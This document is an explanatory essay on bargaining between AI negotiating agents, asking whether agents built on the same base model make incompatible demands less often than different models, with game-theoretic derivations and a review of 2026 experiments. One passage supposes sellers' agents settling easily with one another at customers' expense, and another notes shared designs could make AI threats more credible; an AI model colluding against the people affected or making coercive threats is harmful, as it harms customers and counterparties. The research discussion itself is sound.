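# Model monoculture, model diversity and incompatible demands between AI agents

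## What are incompatible demands, and what does it mean for agents to share a model?

Two parties to a bargain make incompatible demands when their claims add up to more than there is to divide. Economists have studied such demands since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly between people or idealised rational players. They can now also arise between AI agents, programs that run on a large language model and negotiate prices, contract terms or settlements for a client. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) describes emerging marketplaces in which such agents bargain on both sides. Two of these agents may run on the same model, and it is an open question whether that makes deals fail more or less often.

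A manufacturer needs a component that a supplier makes. A contract would create a surplus of 100, which means the component is worth 100 more to the manufacturer than it costs the supplier to produce. Each firm delegates the bargaining to an AI agent, and each agent must state how much of the surplus it wants for its client without seeing the other's answer. Both claim 60. The claims add up to 120, which is more than the surplus, so there is no contract and both firms get nothing. Either firm would have been better off with 40, or even 10.

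### The Nash demand game

Game theorists know this situation as the Nash demand game, after the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, approached bargaining in two ways. He wrote down axioms that a solution should satisfy and deduced that only one solution satisfies them. Separately, he modelled the negotiation itself as a non-cooperative game, one in which each player chooses a move alone. The demand game belongs to this second approach. With a sum $S$ to divide and claims $x_1$ and $x_2$, player $i$ receives

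$$u_i(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } x_1 + x_2 \le S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the agents together claim less than the full sum, nobody gets the remainder. For example, if both ask for 45 out of 100, each gets 45 and the last 10 goes unclaimed.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. Suppose the supplier's agent claims 40. The manufacturer's agent gets 59 if it claims 59, 60 if it claims 60, and nothing if it claims 61, so 60 is its best response. Likewise, 40 is the supplier's agent's best response to a claim of 60, so (60, 40) is an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to (50, 50), (70, 30), (99, 1) and every other exact split of 100, which makes 101 equilibria in whole numbers. There is also an equilibrium in which both agents claim 100 and get nothing, because the claims would still total more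 than 100 if either agent lowered its own to any positive amount.

The claims of 60 and 60 in the example are not an equilibrium, because either agent would have dropped to 40 had it known the other's number. But 60 was the best response to a counterpart who asks for 40, and the payoffs gave neither agent any reason to expect a different counterpart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* describes this as the equilibrium selection problem, in which a game has several equilibria and a rational player must decide which one to settle on. Theorists have proposed so many refinements of the equilibrium concept that, in many games, each equilibrium is supported by at least one of them. The players then have to choose among refinements, which is no easier.

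Most real negotiations run over several turns, which gives the parties a chance to correct themselves. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) models a repeated version. If the claims in a round are compatible, a player who asked for no more than half raises its next claim. If they clash, it stays close to its old claim because it infers that the other side asked for far too much. Agents can still end up with incompatible demands when the bargaining has a deadline, because the positions they hold when time runs out work like simultaneous claims. In one run of the simulated policy negotiations in *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), where language models played the parties, one agent used its final turn to make a counterproposal that struck out another party's cost-recovery clause, and the run ended with the demands still in conflict.

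A failed deal of this kind differs from a correct refusal. If the component costs the supplier 90 to make and is worth at most 80 to the manufacturer, there is no surplus, and the agents are right not to sign a contract. The disagreement rate therefore counts only encounters where a deal was possible but the agents ended with incompatible demands.

### A demand is a number, a norm is a rule

Two agents can make incompatible demands because they divide a surplus by different rules. Suppose the contract requires a new production line, for which the manufacturer puts up 60 per cent of the capital and the supplier does 60 per cent of the work. The manufacturer's agent divides the surplus of 100 in proportion to capital and claims 60. The supplier's agent divides it in proportion to work and also claims 60, so the claims add up to 120 and the deal fails. If both agents divide by capital, the same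 rule leads the manufacturer's agent to claim 60 and the supplier's agent to claim 40, and the deal goes through.

The rule in this example is a bargaining norm, which determines the right division from the facts of a case. A demand is the number that follows from the norm for one side. "The agents think alike" can thus mean that they make the same demand or that they share a norm. Identical demands are compatible only if each is for half or less. Agents that share a norm make compatible demands, at least when both see the same facts and the norm assigns shares to both sides at once.

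*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) formalizes this idea as a bargaining problem, a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria in which the parties prefer different ones. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one party better off without making the other worse off. Some rule has to select among these equilibria, and the paper expresses such rules as welfare functions, which score an outcome for both parties together. The utilitarian function adds the two payoffs, the egalitarian function takes the smaller one, and the Nash function multiplies them.

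Their example is an uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. Maximising the sum of the players' payoffs favours one concert, maximising the smaller payoff favours the other, and maximising the product favours a coin toss that both players can see. A reasonable person could defend any of these choices.

Norms still rule out some outcomes. Given a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), all three formulas pick the first, which has the larger sum (25 against 12), the larger minimum payoff (10 against 1) and the larger product (150 against 11). In a fully symmetric game, where the players could swap places without changing anything, every impartial formula recommends the same even-handed solution, provided the players can coordinate on a shared random signal. Disagreement over norms therefore requires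 some asymmetry, such as differences between two firms in costs, capital, risk and alternatives.

Stastny and colleagues worry that two companies will train their negotiators separately, each with a defensible norm in mind, and discover the mismatch only when the systems meet. Their experiments used small learning agents, some of which took an explicit welfare function as an input. A commercial language model has no such explicit function. Its norm, if it has a stable one, has to be inferred from the claims it makes across many cases, and it may well apply one norm to a parts contract and another to a divorce settlement.

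### What two agents can have in common

An AI negotiator has several layers, and two agents can share some of them without the rest. The bottom layer is the base model, a trained network that a vendor such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic offers to many customers. It consists of billions of numbers called weights, and two firms that buy access to the same version get the same weights. A firm may then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on the firm's own examples, which changes the weights for that firm alone. The top layer is the system prompt, a standing text in which the firm sets out the agent's role and limits. Two agents share a base model if they started from the same weights, even if their owners have since fine-tuned them differently or given them different system prompts.

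Agents with different weights can still have much in common, because vendors train on overlapping text. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and human subjects open questions such as "name a city in the world", with no reward for matching anyone. The agreement rate, the probability that two independent agents give the same answer to the same question, was 14 per cent for two people, 37 per cent for two different language models and 58 per cent for two instances of one model. These figures don't directly estimate how often the models' bargaining norms coincide, since naming a city is very different from dividing a surplus.

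Agents from the same vendor do not necessarily behave alike. Affonso ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 standard games and found that vendor predicted a model's willingness to cooperate better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. But across successive generations of OpenAI's smaller models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, while Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. If one of two agents from the same vendor is a version behind, they could differ more in how often they cooperate than two agents from rival vendors. Models that are alike in one respect may also differ in another. When models played against each other in the bargaining games, their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the sum, and their cooperation rates did not predict these demands.

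Inside the networks the picture is similar. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, fed the same texts to 23 open-weight models and scored, for all 276 pairs, how similarly the two networks encode them. Models from one family usually scored higher with each other than with outsiders. But the lowest score of all, 0.106, belonged to two sizes of Google's Gemma 3; the highest, 0.92, belonged to Microsoft's Phi-4 paired with itself. (Even identical models score below 1 on this measure, because it averages over layers that do not correspond.)

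Fine-tuning and prompts can make agents more alike or less alike. Affonso cites evidence that fine-tuning on one narrow task can change a model's conduct in unrelated areas, so two firms that began with the same weights may unintentionally end up with agents that behave differently. Two firms with different base models can also write the same division rule into their system prompts.

Even perfect copies of a model have different instructions from their clients and different private facts, such as the lowest price the supplier can survive on. They also represent different sides, and the side matters a great deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports simulated supply-chain negotiations in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played both buyer and seller. The buyer took 37.9 per cent of the surplus and the seller took the rest. As buyer against the flagship models of Google and Alibaba, GPT-5.2 took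 54.7 per cent. A model's share therefore varies with its side and its opponent.

### Copies are draws from one distribution

Two copies of a model can give different answers to the same question, because a language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and normally samples from them. Ballestero and colleagues therefore treat an agent as a model together with the message it receives, which determine a probability distribution over answers. If one agent gives answer $r$ with probability $p_r$ and another gives it with probability $q_r$, their agreement rate is $\sum_r p_r q_r$. For two copies with the same message, this becomes $\sum_r p_r^2$, which is below 1 unless the model always gives the same answer. In the open-question experiment, this rate ranged from 27 per cent for a small DeepSeek model to 92 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

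Suppose two copies of a model are dividing the surplus of 100, and each independently claims 50 with probability 0.7, 55 with probability 0.2 and 60 with probability 0.1, whichever side it is on. They name the same number 54 per cent of the time ($0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01$), but they reach a deal only when both claim 50, which happens 49 per cent of the time. In the remaining 5 per cent of cases where they match, both claim 55 or both claim 60, so their demands add up to more than 100.

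Ballestero and colleagues show that two agents are certain to match if they use the same model, receive the same message, and the model is deterministic, meaning it involves no randomness. Vendors can come close to determinism by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the sampling, and lower temperatures did raise agreement in the experiments. But bargaining breaks the condition on messages, because one agent is told to act for the buyer and the other for the seller, so even two fully deterministic copies of a model may not match.

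Agents can also share a model without knowing that they do. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), thirteen models played one-shot games without communication, each knowing only that its counterparts ran the same model. In the two-player games, two of the strongest models consistently did better than the Nash equilibrium benchmark, while most of the open-weight models made partial gains that varied sharply from game to game. Knowing that the other player is the same model may add little, however. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that they faced either a copy of themselves or "another person", the models' written reasoning differed noticeably between the two cases, but their success rates hardly changed on average.

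### From pairs to populations

A same-model pair is two bargaining agents that run on the same base model, and a mixed pair is two that run on different ones. Across a whole market, a monoculture is a population in which most agents run on one base model, and a mixed population is one in which several base models hold substantial shares. Both kinds of population contain some pairs of each kind. Ballestero and colleagues use "monoculture" to mean similar behaviour, whatever its cause, so a market divided among five vendors could still be something of a monoculture in their sense if the five models tend to give the same answers.

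Running two negotiators on the same model may help them reach a deal, since agents that apply one norm to the same facts will name compatible shares. Some writers expect for this reason that similar AIs will rarely fail to reach a deal. A shared model may also do harm. If it has a habit of asking for 60, both copies will ask for 60, and their demands will be incompatible. Even a market of copies that nearly always reach a deal could have other problems. One error in the shared model could spoil most of the market's contracts at once, which is the danger that theories of algorithmic monoculture describe, or sellers' agents that settle easily with one another could do so at the customers' expense.

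## When does following the same rule make two agents' demands fit together?

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems will probably resemble one another closely, and that bargaining failures between them are therefore relatively unlikely. He had very large stakes in mind, including failures that cause suffering on a vast scale, but the reasoning would apply just as well to two agents haggling over a parts contract. It goes roughly like this:

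1. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it. A developer that has trained one can afford to run many copies, and will adapt those copies to new tasks because training a fresh system for each task would cost much more.
2. Most other organisations will buy or license the same system, because training a competitor is too expensive.
3. The few that do compete, such as a state that doesn't trust another state's AI, will copy the method that has already worked, because a failed training run is a costly mistake.
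4. Developers will use their systems to help build the next ones, or fine-tune the old into the new, so the likeness will carry over from one generation to the next.
5. Systems that share a design, and perhaps nearly all their weights, will find it very easy to coordinate.
6. A failed bargain is a failure of coordination, so such systems will rarely fail to strike one.

Hubinger also expected less careful developers to enter the field eventually, but with systems too far behind the leaders to matter much. He made an exception for acausal trade, in which agents coordinate by reasoning about each other without contact.

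Steps 1 to 4 support the claim that agents will be alike, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher in the discussion, added a historical argument for it. Rival air forces have tended to fly very similar planes at any given time, mostly biplanes in the First World War and metal monoplanes in the Second. Hubinger gave a single sentence to step 5, which goes from likeness to easy deals.

### Replies to Hubinger

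Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, answered that step 5 proves too much, since humans are structurally very similar to one another and still fail to coordinate and strike bargains. He added that even identical systems could come into conflict because of indexical preferences, which refer to whoever holds them. For example, two copies of an agent may both want "my client" to get the larger share. Their preferences are the same in one sense, but they conflict because the copies have different clients.

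Shah thought Hubinger might expect AI systems to be far more alike than humans and to lack indexical preferences, and he disagreed with both ideas. Hubinger accepted that AIs will have indexical preferences, at least if they serve humans who have them, but still thought AIs would be much more alike than people are. His main point, though, was that most of the danger lies in bargaining between people whose AI shares their aims and an AI with aims of its own. If all AI systems are alike, either all of them share their makers' aims or none do, so this bargaining never happens. Hubinger granted that groups of people whose AIs share their aims would still bargain with one another, and that this would carry some risk, but he thought the risk much smaller.

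This answer greatly narrows the claim, because two firms whose AI negotiators faithfully represent them are the case that Hubinger set aside as less risky.

Jesse Clifton, who went on to write the paper on normative disagreement with Stastny, thought that more likeness probably does reduce bargaining failure, but he wasn't sure by how much. He asked how a shared design would help agents that have different goals, and suggested a few ways:

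- Agents with similar architectures may find it easier to verify things about each other. This would help when a deal is at risk because one side can't prove its costs or can't make a believable promise. It would also make threats more believable, so agents might make more of them.
- Agents with similar weights will tend to have similar ways of modelling their counterparts and similar notions of fairness.
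- Some techniques for avoiding conflict work only if both sides use them, which is more likely if both run on the same system.

Clifton objected to the point about fairness because firms will tune their copies to represent them, which may make the copies' notions of fairness diverge. Hubinger replied that bargaining between such copies would amount to bargaining between humans with AI assistants, which he expected to go much better because humans are less inclined to carry out crazy threats. That may be true, but neither firm made a threat in the parts contract, and the deal still failed because both agents claimed 60.

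Hubinger and Shah also disagreed about how much fine-tuning matters. Shah expected developers to use similar learning algorithms but very different fine-tuning data, and thought that systems' aims would depend heavily on that data. Hubinger thought that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly tells it which task to do, without changing whether it is really trying to do that task. Even if he is right, two systems that are both trying to get a good deal for their clients can have different ideas of what is fair.

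### Why two reasonable norms clash

The uneven Bach-or-Stravinsky game that Stastny and colleagues use shows how this happens. If both players attend the Bach concert, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both attend the Stravinsky concert, each gets 2. If they go to different concerts, both get nothing.

The utilitarian rule picks Bach, because the payoffs add up to 5 there and 4 at Stravinsky. The egalitarian rule picks Stravinsky, where the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. The product of the payoffs is 4 at either concert, but a coin toss that both players can see gives them average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5.

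Now suppose two companies train their agents separately. The first player's agent follows the utilitarian rule and goes to Bach, while the second player's agent follows the egalitarian rule and goes to Stravinsky, so both get nothing. If the agents swap rules, each goes to the concert the other prefers and both still get nothing, so this can happen without either agent being greedy.

The Nash demand game is more forgiving, because agents that claim too little still get a deal. In the parts contract, the manufacturer puts up 60 per cent of the capital and the supplier does 60 per cent of the work, so there are four possible combinations of norms:

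| Manufacturer's agent divides by | Supplier's agent divides by | Claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | capital | 60 and 40 | deal |
| work | work | 40 and 60 | deal |
| capital | work | 60 and 60 | no deal |
| work | capital | 40 and 40 | deal, with 20 unclaimed |

If each agent chose its norm by tossing its own coin, a quarter of the deals would fail and another quarter would leave 20 unclaimed. Neither would happen if both agents got the same norm from a shared base model, even if the norm was a bad one. "Divide by capital" may be unfair to the supplier, but the claims still add up to 100.

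A shared norm has less to do in a symmetric game, where all impartial rules agree anyway. In the even version of Bach or Stravinsky, one concert pays the players 3 and 2 and the other pays them 2 and 3, and every such rule recommends a coin toss that both can see, which is worth 2.5 to each of them on average. (Stastny and colleagues also propose agents that can switch between norms, which would make it less important to start with the same one.)

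### Agents that are alike in how they read the norm

Two agents that follow the same norm won't always get the same number from it. To "divide in proportion to what each side contributes", for example, they have to put a value on each contribution, and they may value a patent or a promise to deliver at short notice differently. Whether their demands fit together depends on how close their valuations are.

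Let the surplus be 1, and suppose that the norm gives party A a share $s$ and party B the rest. A's agent reads the facts of the case and estimates this share as $s_A$. B's agent estimates the same share as $s_B$. Each agent also leaves a safety margin, $m_A$ or $m_B$, by claiming a little less than it thinks its client is due. So A's agent claims $s_A - m_A$ and B's agent claims $1 - s_B - m_B$. These claims add up to more than 1 exactly when

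$$s_A - s_B > m_A + m_B.$$

The deal fails if the share A's agent thinks A deserves exceeds the share B's agent thinks A deserves by more than the two margins combined. This condition does not depend on the true value of $s$, so a norm that divides 60 to 40 is no riskier than one that divides evenly.

Now let each reading vary around $s$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two readings. The correlation is 0 if one agent's error is no guide to the other's, and 1 if the agents always make the same error. The gap between the readings then has variance

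$$\operatorname{Var}(s_A - s_B) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

The gap shrinks towards zero as the agents become more alike, because shared errors cancel out. If both agents overestimate the manufacturer's contribution by 10 points, the manufacturer's agent claims 10 points too much, the supplier's agent claims 10 points too little, and the deal goes through.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the norm divides the surplus evenly and each agent leaves a margin of 5 points out of 100, so the average claim is 45. Let the readings be normally distributed with $\sigma = 0.10$, or 10 points. If the readings are independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the deal fails in the 24 per cent of cases where the gap exceeds the combined margin of 10 points. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard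 deviation falls to about 4.5 points and only about 1 per cent of deals fail.

Independent agents could also reduce their failure rate to 1 per cent by leaving larger margins, but each could then claim only about 34, and nearly a third of the surplus would go unclaimed.

### Agents that are alike in how much they claim

Two agents can also share a habit that is unrelated to the merits of the case. For example, their model may tend to start with a high demand, or may have learned from its training text that a confident negotiator asks for 55. The habit then pushes both agents' claims in the same direction.

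Suppose that the agents simply claim $d_A$ and $d_B$ for their own clients, again with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$. What matters now is the sum of the claims, which has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(d_A + d_B) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 + 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1+\rho).$$

The sign in front of $\rho$ is now reversed, so the sum varies more when the agents are more alike. With an average claim of 45 and the same $\sigma$ of 10 points, independent agents again fail in 24 per cent of cases. At a correlation of 0.9, they fail in about 30 per cent.

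| Correlation $\rho$ | Deals that fail if agents are alike in reading the norm | Deals that fail if agents are alike in how much they claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 30% |
| 1 | 0% | 31% |

*Illustration only: normal distributions, $\sigma = 0.10$, average claim 0.45.*

A mixed pair does better here because a bold agent sometimes meets a modest one. If one model always claims 55 and another always claims 35, two copies of the bold model never reach a deal, since their claims add up to 110. A bold agent and a modest one always reach a deal, since their claims add up to 90, but the modest agent's client gets the smaller share.

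In this example, similarity between the agents can help much more than it can hurt. A shared reading of the norm can reduce failures to zero, while a shared tendency to claim high or low raises the standard deviation of the sum of their claims by a factor of at most $\sqrt{2}$. But that factor matters more when failures are already rare. If the average claim were 36, agents with independent claims would fail about 2.4 per cent of the time, and agents with perfectly correlated claims about 8.1 per cent.

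The effect also reverses if the average claim is above half. At an average of 55, a deal succeeds only if at least one agent asks for unusually little. Independent agents fail 76 per cent of the time, while agents whose claims have a correlation of 0.9 fail 70 per cent of the time, because they sometimes both ask for little at once.

A shared base model probably makes agents alike in both ways. Suppose that a claim consists of a reading of the norm, with standard deviation $\sigma_n$, plus a personal tendency to ask for more or less, with standard deviation $\sigma_g$. If the two parts are independent of each other and sharing a model gives both of them a correlation of $\rho$, the combined claims have variance

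$$2(\sigma_n^2 + \sigma_g^2) - 2\rho(\sigma_n^2 - \sigma_g^2).$$

As long as the average claim is below half, similarity between agents reduces failures if they differ more in how they read the norm than in how boldly they claim, and increases failures if they differ more in boldness. In the example above, a correlation of 0.9 cuts failures from 24 to 15 per cent if readings of the norm account for four fifths of the variance, but the same correlation raises failures to 28 per cent if they account for only one fifth.

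I think this is the main thing missing from step 5 of Hubinger's argument.

 
Structural similarity could mean either kind of likeness, and the two have opposite effects on whether demands fit together.

### Can agents reason their way to compatible demands?

An agent that understands this reasoning might ask for less, or wait to see what the other side wants. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, Anthony DiGiovanni explains why a capable agent might refuse to do either. He imagines two advanced AIs, Alice and Bob, that can bind themselves to conditional commitments. Each submits a program that sets its demands partly in response to the other's program.

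Bob could avoid a clash by looking at Alice's program before he chooses his own. But if he looks first, he probably means to adapt to what he finds, so Alice does better by adding a clause in advance that demands more from anyone who looks. Bob then gets a worse deal if he looks, while committing blind risks a clash but gets him a better deal if Alice goes along with it. He may prefer to commit blind, depending on his values, beliefs and tolerance for risk.

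Bob could instead submit a program that lowers its demands whenever the two sets of demands would clash. Alice can respond in the same way, by demanding more from programs that back down. The safety margins in the derivation have a similar weakness. If Alice knows that Bob always leaves a 5-point margin, she can claim 5 more points without risking the deal.

Copies of one model might be able to avoid incompatible demands in a way that other agents can't. Suppose an agent is considering raising its claim from 50 to 60 and knows its counterpart is a copy. It could reason that the copy will think the same way and reach the same conclusion, so the choice is between 50 each and nothing. Their shared habit of claiming would then become an advantage, since both copies would see that asking for more than half leaves them with nothing.

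DiGiovanni doubts that advanced agents can generally count on this. Two agents may share a decision theory, meaning an abstract standard for what makes a choice good, without sharing the whole process that leads from evidence to a choice. They may model the problem differently, consider different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts when the ideal calculation is too hard. He expects several clusters of agents that reason in similar ways, and expects that only agents in the same cluster can predict each other accurately from similarity alone.

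Two copies of a base model seem like good candidates for a cluster, so DiGiovanni's argument applies more strongly to mixed pairs than to same-model pairs. But he adds that even agents with identical procedures may have different evidence when they commit, and copies that work for opposing clients nearly always do. Today's models may not reason this way anyway. Ballestero and colleagues found that telling a model it faced a copy of itself hardly changed its success rate. DiGiovanni claims only that none of these devices guarantees compatible demands, not that clashes are inevitable.

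### When both agents lean towards their own clients

The derivation for a shared norm assumed that an agent's errors don't depend on which side it represents, but people's errors do. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein review the evidence in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), including experiments they ran with colleagues based on a real lawsuit over a traffic accident.

Pairs of participants read the same case file. One played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. Plaintiffs still guessed higher amounts than defendants did. Pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle.

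In a later experiment, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle when they learned their roles before reading the file, compared with 6 per cent when they learned them afterwards. This suggests that people read the evidence in their own side's favour, and don't merely exaggerate once the bargaining begins. In another experiment, failures fell from 35 to 4 per cent when the researchers asked participants to list the weaknesses of their own case.

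This is called self-serving bias, and two identical agents could both have it. Suppose that each agent reads the norm correctly and then shifts the answer in its own client's favour by an amount $b$. A's agent claims $s + b - m_A$ and B's agent claims $1 - s + b - m_B$, so the deal fails if $2b$ is larger than the combined margins. Making the agents more alike doesn't help, because they are already identical and the bias they share is what makes their demands incompatible.

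Similarity between agents can even make things worse. In the earlier example, with margins of 5 points each, suppose that each agent shades its reading by 8 points in its own favour. The claims now add up to 106 on average. If the agents' errors are independent, they sometimes offset this excess, and 66 per cent of deals fail. With a correlation of 0.9, they do so much less often, and 91 per cent fail. A shared reading of the norm makes the outcome more predictable, so it reduces failures when the average claims fit within the surplus and increases them when they don't.

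We can't tell from the experiments with people how large the shading would be for an AI agent. But firms that deploy negotiators have an obvious reason to instruct them to favour their clients, and the human writing that models are trained on includes many examples of advocates who believe their own side. If the slant comes from the role and not from the model, changing one side's model won't remove it. The order of events in the lawsuit experiment suggests asking the agent for the right division before telling it which side it represents.

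### When nothing tells the two sides apart

Identical agents can also fail because they cannot take different roles. Suppose two copies of a deterministic model receive the same message, which tells them to claim a share of 100 but doesn't identify either copy. Both will claim the same number, so the deal goes through if that number is 50 or less, but fails every time they play if it is 51. An agent that claims 51 would do better against a different model that claims 45.

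The Nash demand game has a safe answer for such a pair, since both can claim 50, but some disputes don't have one. Two firms may each want their own standard contract to govern a deal, for example, and they can't use half of each. This has the structure of the even Bach-or-Stravinsky game, in which a player gets 3 if both choose its favourite, 2 if both choose the other's favourite, and nothing if they choose differently. If two deterministic copies know only that "one of these contracts suits your client better", they will either both insist on their own or both give way to the other, so they will choose different contracts and get nothing.

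Randomness helps a little. If each copy independently insists on its own contract with probability $p$, they end up with the same contract with probability $2p(1-p)$, and each gets $5p(1-p)$ on average. This average is highest when $p$ is one half, where it is 1.25. If they instead choose the contract by a coin toss that both can see, each gets 2.5 on average, twice as much.

The coin works because it is a cue, something that both agents can observe and that picks out one outcome. A cue doesn't have to be random. The agents could instead go by which firm is the buyer, which one opened the talks or which name comes first in the alphabet, provided that both know the answer and draw the same conclusion from it. The rule "use the buyer's contract" settles the dispute between two identical copies because one knows that it represents the buyer and the other knows that it doesn't.

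A shared base model can therefore help in another way. Two agents that both know who the buyer is can still fail to agree if one vendor's model has learned that the buyer's contract applies and the other's has learned that the seller's does. Two copies of either model would agree immediately.

Cues also matter for dividing money when the right division is uneven. Two copies can't claim 60 and 40 unless their messages indicate which one should claim 60. Usually that cue will be the agent's role, which also triggered the bias in the lawsuit experiments. An agent that knows it represents the buyer can claim the buyer's share, but it can also convince itself that the buyer deserves more.

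## Do copies of one model clash less often than different models?

Similarity between two agents can prevent clashes or cause them, and we can't tell from theory which effect is larger in practice. The best evidence would come from an experiment that puts the same models into same-model and mixed pairs and counts the failures. One such experiment appeared in 2026, and its result is easier to interpret if we first know how similar the models are and how much they usually claim.

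### Matching and differing on purpose

Ballestero and colleagues found that, with no reason to match, two copies of a model name the same city or colour far more often than two people do. They also ran two versions of the experiment with rewards. In one, an agent earned a reward only if it gave the same answer as its counterpart, and in the other, only if the two answers differed. Each of 301 people answered twelve questions in one version, and each of the 16 models answered every question 50 times per version.

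| Agreement rate | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Lower numbers are better in the last column, because agents that agree get nothing. Copies therefore succeeded 73 per cent of the time when they had to differ, compared with 91 per cent for different models and 96 per cent for people. Using copies instead of different models raised the success rate by 19 percentage points in the matching task and lowered it by 18 in the differing task.

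Individual models varied widely around these averages. Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed with its copies 92 per cent of the time when told to match and 93 per cent when told to differ, so the instruction made practically no difference. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with its copies 75 per cent of the time when told to match and 11 per cent when told to differ. Models that reason step by step before answering were better at differing than models that don't, and about equally good at matching. The researchers collected these answers in November 2025, and vendors withdrew two of the 16 models before the follow-up experiments were complete.

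In theory, giving different answers is easier than giving the same one. With $n$ possible answers, an agent that picks one at random will differ from its counterpart with probability $(n-1)/n$, whatever the counterpart does, but will match it with probability only $1/n$. Two copies picking at random from the same 100 cities would collide once in a hundred attempts on average. The models' written reasoning usually identified the right approach, naming something obscure, but copies often settled on the same obscure answer. When Ballestero and colleagues had each model write out up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, copies agreed 12 per cent of the time and different models 4 per cent. The models could therefore randomise better than they had without this instruction, though still not perfectly.

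Fully deterministic copies given the same message always make the same choice, so they get the highest possible payoff when they need to match and the lowest when they need to differ. Lowering the temperature makes real models more deterministic, and copies then agreed more often even when they were supposed to differ. Agreement fell at the highest temperature, but by too little to rule out chance. A firm that lowers the temperature to make its negotiator more predictable also makes it more likely to clash with a copy of itself when the two need to do different things.

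Copies of one model might behave less alike when they act for different clients. In a related test, the researchers told 14 of the models that they were playing for a person of a particular age, sex, occupation, ethnicity and education, using 50 profiles drawn from their human participants. The copies' answers moved closer to the human pattern, but the copies were still much worse than people at giving different answers. Between different models, the profiles made matching harder and differing no easier. Ballestero and colleagues also mention a 2025 bargaining study by Alex Imas and co-authors, which found no evidence that deals struck through AI agents were more uniform than deals between people. That study kept the model fixed and let different people write the instructions, so instructions about how to bargain may make copies differ more than a description of the client does.

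### Which of the two tasks is a demand game?

Avoiding a clash can require agents to match or to differ. If the facts and a shared norm fix the division at 60 for the buyer and 40 for the seller, both agents have to pick that same division. This is a matching task even though their claims are different numbers, and so is an equal split, where both need to think of 50. The agents have to differ when one side must give way and nothing indicates which side it should be, as when two firms each want their own standard contract.

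A demand game is less strict than a matching task, because claims of 45 and 50 don't match but still make a deal. It is stricter than a differing task, where any two different answers succeed, because claims of 60 and 50 differ and still fail. The rates in the table therefore can't be read as rates of successful deals, but they do suggest that copies will do well at some bargains and badly at others.

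*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* found the same split when models played copies of themselves for payoffs. The researchers scored each result from −1, the worst joint outcome, to 1, the best, with 0 being what the pair would get in the worst equilibrium that treats both players alike. Several of the smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5 in games that pay only if the players choose different actions, but above zero in games that reward matching. In Bach or Stravinsky, Google's Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88.

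Chicken is the closest of these to a demand game. Each player prefers to hold firm, but if both do, they get the worst outcome. A demand game in which each side can claim only 40 or 60 has nearly this structure, because two claims of 60 leave both with nothing and a lone claim of 60 wins the larger share. Most of the open-weight models scored near zero at chicken, so being copies gave them no reliable way to decide who should back down. The two strong commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, stayed well above zero. Copies can therefore avoid clashing if the model is good enough at spotting a way to tell the two sides apart. There were no mixed pairs, so these scores don't show whether two different models would have done better.

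A clear cue can make up for differences between models. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions where the players had to choose the same option without talking. Models from one family coordinated substantially better with each other than a mixed group did, because their answers were less varied. More reasoning didn't help. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B often wrote increasingly long rationales and then chose the first option on a randomly ordered list.

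They also used a game of simultaneous claims called the Bargaining Table. Two players sit at different positions on a board with several disks on it, and each secretly assigns every disk either to itself or to the other player. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value. If they don't, both players lose a fifth of its value. With $k$ disks there are $2^k$ equilibria, one for every way of dividing them without a dispute. The rules don't single out any of these divisions, but the players can use their positions to choose one, because each disk is closer to one player than to the other.

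Aharon and colleagues paired the models' choices with those students had made in an earlier study. GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a simple program that gives each disk to the nearer player. With the plain instructions, the 120B model earned about 29 points on average and the students paired with it earned about 32. The smaller 20B version also earned about 28, but the students paired with it earned only 19. A person and a language model have much less in common than two language models, yet their claims fitted together fairly well when the larger model played, because the positions of the disks let them coordinate without sharing a base model.

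### How much do models claim?

Two agents that each claim less than half of the sum can't clash, whichever models they run on. In the Nash demand game that Affonso ran, Anthropic's models claimed between 32 and 41 per cent on average, and OpenAI's newest models claimed more.

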